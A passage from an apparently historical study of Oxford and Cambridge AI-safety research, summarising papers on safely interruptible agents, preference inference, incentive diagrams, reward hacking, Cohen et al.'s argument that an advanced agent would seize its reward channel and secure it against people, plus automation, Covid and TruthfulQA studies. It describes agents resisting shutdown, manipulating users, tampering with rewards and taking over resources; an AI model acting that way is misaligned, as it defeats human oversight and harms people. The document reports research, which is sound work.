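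AGI-12, held in Oxford in December 2012, is another possible case. Armstrong helped to run the conference, and its proceedings include two papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on the theory of intelligent agents. Armstrong later wrote "Safely interruptible agents" with Orseau, who was then at Google DeepMind. They may have met at the conference, but the proceedings don't establish that Orseau attended, because Ring could have presented both papers.

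Both of Armstrong's papers are technical, have co-authors from outside FHI, and are the sort of result a good workshop might produce. Neither paper's known partner came from a British university department, although engineers and computer scientists at Oxford could have attended FHI's workshops without flying.

### The malicious-use workshop and its report

On 19 and 20 February 2017, FHI, CSER and CFI held a rare joint workshop in Oxford on how criminals, hostile states and other bad actors might misuse AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 20 February 2018. It forecast misuse over the next few years and recommended ways to reduce it.

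The first author was Miles Brundage, who had followed FHI's meetings for some time. He contributed a paper on the limits of machine ethics to AGI Impacts in 2012 and spoke about responsible innovation at Müller's conference in 2013. His case is a good example of what repeated meetings can do, since he was interested in the policy side of AI, kept coming back and eventually led a major report. The second author was Shahar Avin of CSER, and Ben Garfinkel of FHI's governance programme was also near the top of the author list.

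Besides FHI and CSER, the named institutions behind the report include the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. None of these three is a university department. Other institutions also took part, so finding out how many authors came from British machine learning groups would require checking every author's affiliation.

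The report would not count as joint technical work even if the number were high, because it mainly contributed forecasts and recommendations. A computer scientist can give excellent advice on how attackers might use a learning system without doing new research on such systems. Several organisations clearly managed to write a substantial policy report together within a year.

The two older centres worked together again in September 2019, when Avin led an intensive design session at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore how advanced AI might develop.

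### The Cambridge meetings

The decision theory meetings held at Cambridge from 2015 might have suited joint work between philosophers and computer scientists, because both study how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The SafeAI workshops at AAAI and the AISafety workshops at IJCAI both began in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI are large general AI conferences, so machine learning researchers might attend them whether or not they cared about existential risk.

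Two people with ties to CSER had already taken part in the Oxford events of December 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh organised AGI Impacts just after CSER was announced, and later ran the centre. José Hernández-Orallo, later a CSER research affiliate, co-wrote an AGI-12 paper on measuring social intelligence through experiments in competition and cooperation. Their roles in SafeAI and AISafety still need to be confirmed, as do the numbers of papers submitted and accepted.

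The lack of joint papers from conferences is so far a finding about Oxford only, and evidence from Cambridge could change the overall conclusion. Checking Cambridge would require going through a volume of SafeAI proceedings, picking out the technical papers and looking up each author's affiliation and main post.

### Making the subject respectable

Some AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. According to Sandberg, FHI's members responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences, which helped to establish technical AI safety as "a credible field". He adds that they were also interested in the research for its own sake.

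Sandberg was part of this effort, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success, but the claim is plausible. "Safely interruptible agents" appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where the reviewers had no reason to favour FHI. Getting a paper accepted there probably did more for the subject's reputation than persuading a famous speaker to come to Oxford. Hosting conferences may still have helped, since a doctoral student who saw Russell on an FHI programme might have felt safer taking an interest in the subject, even without ever writing a paper with anyone at FHI.

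## Mathematical papers on agents' goals and incentives

Theory required fewer resources than any other joint work open to the centres and the departments, because a proof needs no robots and very little computing. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers with ties to the centres or the departments published five sets of results on what artificial agents aim at and how those aims can go wrong. None of the papers clearly passes the joint-paper test. FHI's Armstrong wrote his with a company researcher and with a student from Toronto, while the papers by departmental researchers mostly name no centre. One paper from 2022 might still pass, depending on the affiliations it lists.

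### Interrupting an agent while it learns

A supervisor sometimes has to stop a robot in the middle of a task. If the robot is still learning, these interruptions can change what it learns to do. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, going out for a box is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in and had set the rewards correctly. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off button.

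Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

θI(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s).

Here π is the policy the agent is learning, and π_INT is the policy the supervisor makes it follow during an interruption, such as staying still. I(s) is the probability that an interruption is called for in state s, and θ is a cap on how often the interruption takes effect. The cap has to start below 1 because an agent that is always stopped at the same point can't learn what happens beyond it. It then has to rise towards 1 so that interruptions become reliable.

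A policy is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any forced behaviour, there is some rising sequence of caps on the probability of interruption under which the agent comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The test compares the policy's expected return after a long history of interruptions, assuming no more occur, with the best possible return from that point. The strong version of the definition requires the gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does.

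Whether a learning algorithm satisfies the definition can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move the old estimate some way towards a target:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action a′ available in the new state.
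- Sarsa's target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), which uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

If a supervisor forces the agent to take an unrewarding action, Sarsa includes that action when estimating the state's value, while Q-learning still uses the best available action.

The proof that Sarsa fails uses an example with two rooms and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in the first room. It can also earn 1 by moving to the second room, and 1 at each step there unless a supervisor forces it to take an action worth nothing. Without interruptions, moving is better, since it is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second reward is worth at most 0.25 after discounting, and all later rewards together are worth at most 0.5. Moving is then worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns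 to stay in the first room and never corrects the mistake. Q-learning still learns that moving is worth 2.

The guarantee for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps trying every action. One schedule that works sets the cap at 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, so the cap is 0.9 after 100 visits and 0.99 after 10,000. Sarsa is easy to repair. When a supervisor forces an action, the update can instead use one drawn from the agent's own policy.

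Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Some people had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The proof provides a counterexample to the claim that every such agent must resist, but it gives little evidence of how likely a real system is to resist.

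The paper lists Orseau's affiliation as Google DeepMind and Armstrong's as FHI and MIRI, so it doesn't count as joint. Oxford still promoted it as a university achievement. Pickles's news item, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, gave Armstrong's title as the Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, so FHI did have a post with machine learning in its name.

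Other researchers took up the idea within about a year. Leike, Martic and colleagues included a version in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. In their version, an agent can press a button that prevents interruptions, but should leave it alone. They note that the test is only an approximation and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that learn separately, which is harder because interrupting one agent changes the environment in which the others learn.

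The biggest gap is that Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can easily be made safe to interrupt. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy gradient, a common method of this kind, is not safely interruptible as it stands. Developers often use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the finding that Q-learning is safely interruptible doesn't automatically apply to those models. Scheduled interruptions are also unsolved, since a robot that its owner switches off at two every morning should get its work into a safe state beforehand.

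### Inferring what a person wants

Armstrong's next result concerns machines that learn people's goals by watching them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. It has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals, and most versions assume that they choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting things off. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could infer if it didn't know how rational the person was.

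One model divides a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The resulting policy is π = p(R). A machine cannot work out R from π alone, because different pairs of p and R can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers can have the same product.

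Suppose a woman takes the stairs instead of the lift. Each row of the table explains her choice.

| Planner | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the stairs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |

The explanations predict the same choices but would lead a helpful machine to behave differently. If she likes stairs, it should leave her alone. If she hates them and always does the opposite of what she wants, it should steer her into the lift. If she has no preferences, it doesn't matter what the machine does. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because the same three constructions work for any set of choices. The proof holds even if the machine knows exactly what she would do in every possible state.

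Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does little to rule out the three explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives the policy π, so a program for the pair is almost a program for π. A few more lines turn π into any of the three explanations. For example, one can write "reward 1 for whatever π does" and add a loop that picks the highest reward. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 200, none of the three explanations needs more than 10,200 bits. A psychologically realistic account of the woman might need many more.

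A more worrying result is that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of the rewards in the correct reward function and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

These proofs depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is the single character "0". It is also only a conjecture that the realistic explanation is much more complex than the silly ones, though the detail in human irrationality supports it. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Asking people what they want doesn't entirely solve the problem, because their answers can depend on the order of the questions.

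People work out one another's preferences every day. The paper reconciles this with the theorem by arguing that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine would need some of these "normative assumptions" too. Evans and two colleagues had already tried something like this in 2015, by assuming that people have particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferring the preferences and the biases together. The theorem allows such methods, but it implies that their success depends on the assumptions and that more data won't correct bad ones.

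The first page lists Armstrong under FHI and MIRI, and Mindermann under the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto, with a note that Mindermann did the work at FHI. The paper fails the joint-paper test because its machine learning group is Canadian. It would have passed if Mindermann had written it with Armstrong after joining OATML and listed that affiliation.

### Diagrams of incentives

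The next line of work is about what an agent with a known objective would try to influence to achieve it. A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node: chance nodes are features of the world that the agent doesn't directly choose, decision nodes are choices it makes, and utility nodes are things it tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and any other arrow shows cause and effect.

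Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns its reward from clicks. A simplified diagram has three nodes and three arrows:

- posts shown (decision) → user's opinions (chance)
- user's opinions (chance) → clicks (utility)
- posts shown (decision) → clicks (utility)

The designers want the system to find posts the user likes without changing the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. The diagram shows that it might change them for this purpose, because arrows lead from posts to opinions to clicks.

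The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive. The test for one isolates the effect of the agent's choice on the user's opinions from its other effects. If the change in opinions alone would alter the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control opinions. By the theorem, a diagram allows such an incentive on a node exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that node, to a utility node.

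This suggests that the designers can train a separate model of what the user originally liked and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the system's reward, because no arrow leads from the new opinions to the reward. The model has to predict how the user would respond to each post in isolation. If its training data already include the effects of earlier posts, manipulation can still increase the reward.

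Another theorem covers what an agent has an incentive to respond to. Suppose a university trains a program to predict applicants' grades, and race affects which school a student attends, which affects the grade. If the program is given the school, its best predictions will depend on race even though it isn't given the applicant's race. Hiding the school removes the incentive to respond to race. If gender affects neither the school nor the grade, the program has no incentive to respond to gender. To find these cases, one deletes the arrows that bring the agent useless information, then looks for a path from the sensitive characteristic to the decision.

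Everitt and colleagues prove, for each of their criteria, that no choice of numbers can create the incentive without the right kind of path in the diagram, and that at least some choice does when the path exists. A path in a particular product's diagram therefore shows that manipulation could help the system meet its objective, but not that it will or by how much. The diagram must also represent causes correctly, and the theorems cover only a single decision. These limits make the method best suited to ruling out bad incentives early, when designers can still change the objective.

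Defining an agent's incentives took several attempts. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argued that the definitions in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) were too broad. Under the old definition, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way of doing so. They replaced it with one that covers only what the agent can influence, and presented the work at a SafeAI workshop. The paper's first page lists the University of Oxford, DeepMind, Toronto and the Vector Institute, but no existential-risk centre.

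Two other groups of researchers independently proved one of the 2021 theorems, on when information is worth having, after an early version of the paper appeared online. Armstrong, Orseau, Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind used the diagrams in a 2020 paper about agents that learn their reward function as they go.

*Agent Incentives* lists its authors' affiliations on the first page as DeepMind, the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and, for Carey, only the University of Oxford. With these affiliations, it does not qualify as a joint paper. Listing Carey under FHI would add a centre but no British machine learning group, and listing Carey under a department would add a group but no centre. The acknowledgements, which credit a CFI grant and thank Fox, Hammond, Cohen and van Merwijk for comments, show more contact than the affiliations do.

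*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) covers situations where two programs have to anticipate each other, which the theorems about single agents don't. It uses diagrams that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had introduced earlier, in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. In its example, a worker who is naturally hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a hiring program then decides whether to offer a job. The program observes the degree but not the worker's temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. The diagram needs only one node for the hiring decision, while the usual alternative, a tree of every possible sequence of moves, needs four.

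Earlier work on these diagrams mostly looked for Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Some Nash equilibria are implausible. For example, a selling program might threaten to stop trading altogether if a buyer haggles. If the buyer believes the threat, nobody haggles and the equilibrium holds, even though carrying out the threat would ruin the program's owner. Hammond and colleagues define the self-contained parts of a game in these diagrams and require each agent's policy to be sensible in every part, which rules out empty threats. They also add a stricter equilibrium that holds even if other players make small mistakes, and prove that the main concepts carry over when a game tree is translated into a diagram. Their open-source software computes the results.

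Hammond, Fox, Abate and Michael Wooldridge give Oxford computer science email addresses, and Everitt gives a DeepMind one. No existential-risk centre is listed, so the paper does not count as joint work with one. It is good evidence that Oxford's computer scientists were willing to publish on agents' incentives without FHI as a partner.

### Agents that take over their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably also try to control the process that delivers its reward, with catastrophic results. Suppose a supervisor inspects a cleaning robot's work and types in a score between 0 and 1. The robot's experience fits two hypotheses, that clean floors produce reward and that reward is whatever number arrives from the keyboard. As long as the supervisor scores honestly,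 both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so no observation can refute the second.

A clever robot could find out whether the clean floor or the number matters by typing in a 1 itself while the floor is dirty. If only the floor matters, it has lost a minute's work, but if the number matters, it has found a way to get full marks permanently. Since the training process delivers the number, the test will show that the number matters. The robot then has a reason to secure the keyboard against anyone who might take it back. It can always use more energy and materials to reduce even a small risk of losing control of the keyboard, and people need those resources too.

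The argument depends on several assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of taking control of the reward.
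6. It can usually beat less capable opponents, including people, when winning is possible.

Designers can influence whether some of these assumptions hold. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that a system that can only choose between a few harmless actions doesn't satisfy the fifth. Access to the internet would give such a system many more options. The third assumption is harder to judge, because nobody knows in general which of two equally successful explanations a large neural network will adopt.

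Critics have mainly objected that training with rewards needn't produce an agent that wants reward. A monk may understand that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Similarly, an agent might come to value clean floors during training and avoid the keyboard because it understands what the keyboard would do. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discussed whether such systems really optimise reward, and whether a comparison with evolution shows that the worry is misplaced.

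The monk objection is strong against a claim about every system trained with rewards, but weaker against the kind of agent the argument is about, which explicitly predicts future reward and plans to maximise it. How worrying the paper is therefore depends on whether developers will build such planners or ordinary training will produce them by accident. The paper also raises concerns about several possible ways to avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and agents that infer their goals from human behaviour. Inferring goals from behaviour also faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what a person wants from their mistakes.

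The publicity was blunter than the paper's argument. In a popular article for The Decoder, the authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, on the engineering department's website, describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food. It mentions only two assumptions, which makes the conclusion sound more secure than it is. Still, the department was willing to publicise a claim about human extinction under its own name.

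This paper is the most likely to pass the joint-paper test, because Osborne was in Engineering Science and both he and Cohen had some tie to FHI. Its affiliations are sufficient if the first page lists FHI beside the department. It might still not count as technical, since it mainly offers an argument. Whether it passes the stricter test depends on Cohen, whose position at FHI is uncertain.

### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

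People who train an agent usually can't write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy, a simpler reward function that they hope is close enough. Reward hacking happens when the agent does better on the proxy but worse on the true reward, as when a cleaning robot tips out dust to collect it again. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is impossible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on one function and the second scores higher on the other, and unhackable otherwise.

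Take three policies with the following returns.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

B and C make the pair hackable, because C has the higher true return and B has the higher proxy return. If an agent starts at A and moves to C and then B, its proxy return rises from 1 to 2 to 3, while its true return rises from 1 to 3 and then falls to 2. Someone who checked after the first move would conclude that the proxy was working well.

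If the proxy instead gives B and C a return of 2 each, it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable for these three policies. The main theorem is that this no longer holds once the agent has a full range of policies to choose from. For example, the agent could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. Its true return is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, which beats B's 2. Its proxy return is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, which is lower than B's 2, so the proxy is hackable again.

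The policies defined earlier choose actions from the current state, so their choices can't depend on an earlier coin toss. The general proof therefore uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. One can picture these frequencies as a position on a map, with one set of parallel contour lines for the true reward and another for the proxy. If the two sets of lines cross at any angle, moving in some direction increases one return and decreases the other. So when the available policies fill a region of the map, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. The result still holds if the agent uses only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

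The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking, though finding one can be difficult. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot has three rooms to clean, each worth 1. If the robot only has to choose which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards just the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

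The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only behaviour it fails to reward is something wonderful that the agent would never have discovered. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would give it no credit for that. The theorem also doesn't show how often hacking will happen or how bad it will be. In an experimental study from the same year, Pan and others deliberately built imperfect proxies and found hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem explains why careful wording alone can't remove the risk, but the experiments are a better guide to its size. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" recommends using a learned reward function to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone uses it.

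The paper lists Skalse at Oxford, Howe at Mila and the Université de Montréal, and Krasheninnikov and Krueger at Cambridge. It does not count as joint work with a centre because none is listed as an affiliation, although CSER has listed Krueger as a research affiliate. FHI's influence is visible in the references, which include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2011 paper by Dewey, who joined FHI the following year. Citations are much weaker evidence of collaboration than co-authorship, but they show that the centres' questions were reaching people in the departments.

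None of these proofs required a laboratory or much computing power, and the software that accompanied some of them was for small diagrams and games. The department mainly needed a student with time to work on the problem and a supervisor who would accept it as a serious subject. Fox had two such supervisors, Abate and Wooldridge, who became his co-authors. FHI would have needed one researcher who could work through a proof with the student, and from 2011 it had Armstrong. The cost of equipment therefore can't explain why Armstrong published these results with DeepMind and Toronto instead of a machine learning group in Oxford.

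## Experiments and applied models

People connected with the centres ran several experiments with machine learning researchers. The best-known results at Oxford were about jobs and a pandemic, and had little to do with AI safety. Two studies of language models did concern safety, and most of the people who worked on them already knew both the safety problem and the machine learning.

### Which jobs computers could do

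In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. They used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, and applied it to 702 occupations covering about 97% of US employment.

They took their descriptions of each occupation from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor updates by surveying workers. They chose nine of its scores for things they expected to be difficult for machines. Three concerned perception and handling objects, two creativity, and four social skills such as negotiation. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

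No list existed of which occupations a computer could take over, so Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers, and drew on a workshop in Engineering Science, to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if current equipment, given enough data, could do all its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained the classifier to predict these labels from the nine scores.

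It does this by giving each occupation a number f, which one can think of as its automatability, and turning that into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

If f is 0, the probability is 50%, and if f is 2, it is about 88%. The simplest way to calculate f is as a weighted sum of the nine scores. Frey and Osborne got better results from a Gaussian process, which assumes only that occupations with similar scores have similar values of f. An occupation close to several that the researchers labelled 1 gets a high probability, and one unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near 50%. Unlike a weighted sum, a Gaussian process also allows one score to matter only when another is high.

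To test the method, they trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured success with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen automatable occupation a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that isn't automatable. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 and the weighted sum 0.827.

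Of employment across the 702 occupations, 47% was in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk. Another 19% was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in those below 0.3. Most drivers, office clerks and factory workers were in the high-risk group, as were cashiers and telemarketers. Managers, teachers and most health workers were at low risk. The probability tended to fall as wages and education rose.

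The AUC of 0.894 measures the classifier's agreement with labels the researchers had written themselves. If the researchers had all been too optimistic about driverless lorries, a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would make the same mistake. Frey and Osborne did allow for mistakes in the labels. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) explain that the experts had thought waiters safe from automation, but the algorithm classified the job as automatable because its scores resembled those of jobs the experts had called automatable. They count this as a success for the algorithm because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain is weak evidence, and Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019.

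The main criticism is that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Two bookkeepers may both do ledger work that a computer could do, but one may also spend half the week talking to clients. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* allows for such differences within occupations and finds that on average only 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

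Osborne and Frey objected that this lower estimate relied partly on workers' sex, education and income. By that method, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less exposed to driverless cars than a man who has driven one for decades, which makes little sense. They had more respect for a later OECD study that left out these characteristics and estimated 14%. But they doubted that lorry drivers' work varies enough to explain the gap between 14% and 47%, and they expected firms to simplify the work anyway once machines could do it.

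Much of that gap depends on the probability used as the cut-off. Osborne and Frey report that the OECD study gave a further 32% of jobs a 50% to 70% chance of automation. Adding the two groups gives 46% of jobs with at least an even chance, almost the original headline figure. The OECD's method placed the typical job near 50%, so its total is sensitive to the cut-off. Moving the cut-off would have changed the Gaussian process's total less, because it gave most occupations probabilities near 0 or 1.

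The authors also did not always describe the 47% in the same way. In 2018 they wrote that it "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had given no timeline. The original paper disclaims any attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, and it mentions wages, regulation and public resistance as reasons for delay. But it also suggests "perhaps a decade or two", and describes the high-risk occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Sandberg fairly calls the figure widely misunderstood, but the paper's own wording contributed to the misunderstanding.

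Later job figures give the scores only weak support. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from an American technology think tank, compares them with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, shrank by 8.9%. Occupations with higher scores did tend to lose more jobs, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation. Eight years may be too short to test a claim about technical possibility, though the comparison is a fair test of how most newspapers and politicians used the number.

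The study's use of machine learning has also drawn criticism. *Methodological implications of using machine learning to estimate* (2025), by a researcher at the University of Bath, concludes that the study wasn't robust enough to give reliable results and advises against using machine learning for this purpose. It finds similar problems in recent estimates of how generative AI will affect work.

Some parts of Frey and Osborne's list of what is difficult for machines have held up better than others. Their 2013 evidence on social intelligence included the failure of chat programs to pass for people in typed conversation, which would be a poor example now. In 2023 Frey still expected the old bottlenecks to hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*. Economists still use the scores.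 *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) studies American jobs between 2019 and 2024 by combining them with data on how people use Microsoft's Copilot. The 47% is probably best read as what a group of machine learning researchers believed in 2013, extended by an algorithm to jobs they hadn't discussed.

The study was still a success as a collaboration between an economist and a machine learning researcher. Each contributed something the other lacked, and the result reached a far larger audience than any paper on AI safety from Oxford. FHI contributed through Bostrom's programme on future technology, which hosted the workshop with Engineering Science. Bostrom, Armstrong, Dewey, Sandberg and Müller also made suggestions, which the paper acknowledges. Its listed affiliations are Engineering Science and the Oxford Martin School, so it isn't a joint paper with FHI.

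### Government measures against Covid-19

The closest collaboration between FHI and Oxford's machine learning researchers was on epidemiology. In early 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders within days of each other, and it was unclear which measures were working. Brauner, Mindermann, Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each measure in "Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19" (*Science*, 2021). They recorded when each of 41 countries introduced each measure between January and the end of May 2020, and compared those dates with each country's case and death counts.

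The model estimates how much each government measure reduces the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. It gives every country its own starting R and assumes that a measure cuts R by the same proportion wherever a government uses it. It then calculates the expected number of infections, allowing for the delay before they appear as confirmed cases or deaths. Because the model is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible effects for each measure instead of a single number.

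The central estimates were that limiting gatherings to ten people cut R by about 42%, closing schools and universities by 38%, and closing most non-essential face-to-face businesses by 27%. These effects multiply. If R starts at 3, the limit on gatherings brings it to 3 × 0.58 = 1.74, and closing schools and universities brings it to 1.74 × 0.62 = 1.08, so the epidemic still grows slowly. Closing the businesses as well brings R to about 0.79, and the epidemic shrinks.

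A stay-at-home order added only about 13% to the other measures. In its summary of the first-wave results, OATML calls this additional effect "comparatively small". This was the most useful finding for a government, since such an order is also the most drastic of these measures.

The ranges around these estimates were wide, and those for business closures and stay-at-home orders included zero effect. Schools and universities usually closed together, so the data could not show which closures mattered. People were also becoming more careful voluntarily, and a model can easily attribute the effects of that caution to a government order issued a few days later. The researchers checked how the estimates changed under different assumptions and with parts of the data left out, but such checks can't fully make up for the lack of a controlled experiment.

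A follow-up study tested whether the results held in the second wave. The team collected the dates of measures in 114 regions of seven European countries between 1 August 2020 and 9 January 2021. Closures and limits on gatherings still reduced transmission, but by less than in the first wave, and the effect of closing schools shrank especially sharply. This was probably because schools and businesses had become safer, so closing them achieved less. First-wave estimates would therefore have overstated the benefit of closing schools in the second wave.

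Many of the same people also studied mask-wearing and seasonal changes. The mask study used data from 92 regions on six continents. It included a survey with about 20 million responses on mask-wearing, because so many people wore masks voluntarily that the dates of mandates were a poor guide to behaviour. The seasonal study covered 143 European regions. OATML credits Brauner with presenting the work on government measures to bodies including the UK Cabinet Office and the Africa CDC. The *Science* paper was certainly prominent, though OATML, which ranks it seventh in the journal's history by how often others linked to or mentioned it, is describing the work of its own member.

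The *Science* paper lists both FHI and OATML among its affiliations, and its authors include Jan Kulveit of FHI, Gal from Computer Science and Yee Whye Teh from Statistics. It would have passed both tests for a joint paper if its subject had been learning systems. The usual obstacles to working across a university did not stop this group from writing several substantial papers in about two years. The pandemic gave them an urgent question, plenty of public data and a problem that suited the statistics they already knew.

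Mindermann, Brauner and Sharma also worked with Gal on an ordinary machine learning problem, how to avoid wasting training time on useless data. A program learning to recognise animals gains nothing from another clear photograph of a cat that it already gets right, and a dog mislabelled "horse" will only make it less accurate. Their method, RHO-LOSS, compares the program's error on each photograph with that of a second model trained on separate data. Both models have a low error on the clear cat and a high error on the mislabelled dog, so the difference is small in either case. The difference is large for a correctly labelled rare animal that the second model recognises and the program doesn't yet, so the program trains on that photograph. The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2022. The work is technical but doesn't address safety, and if anything, faster training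 helps people build capable systems more cheaply.

### Testing whether language models repeat falsehoods

Language models gave safety researchers something they could test directly. A model learns to predict what people write, and people write many things that aren't true. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model gives it because such answers are common in its training text. For example, they asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and it answered that you may develop arthritis.

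Other errors do not come from imitation. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. Nobody had taught it that wrong answer, and a larger model with more training should do better. A larger model might do worse with imitative falsehoods, because it would be better at imitating the people who believe them.

The TruthfulQA test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and threw out the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model. A typical question is nine words long.

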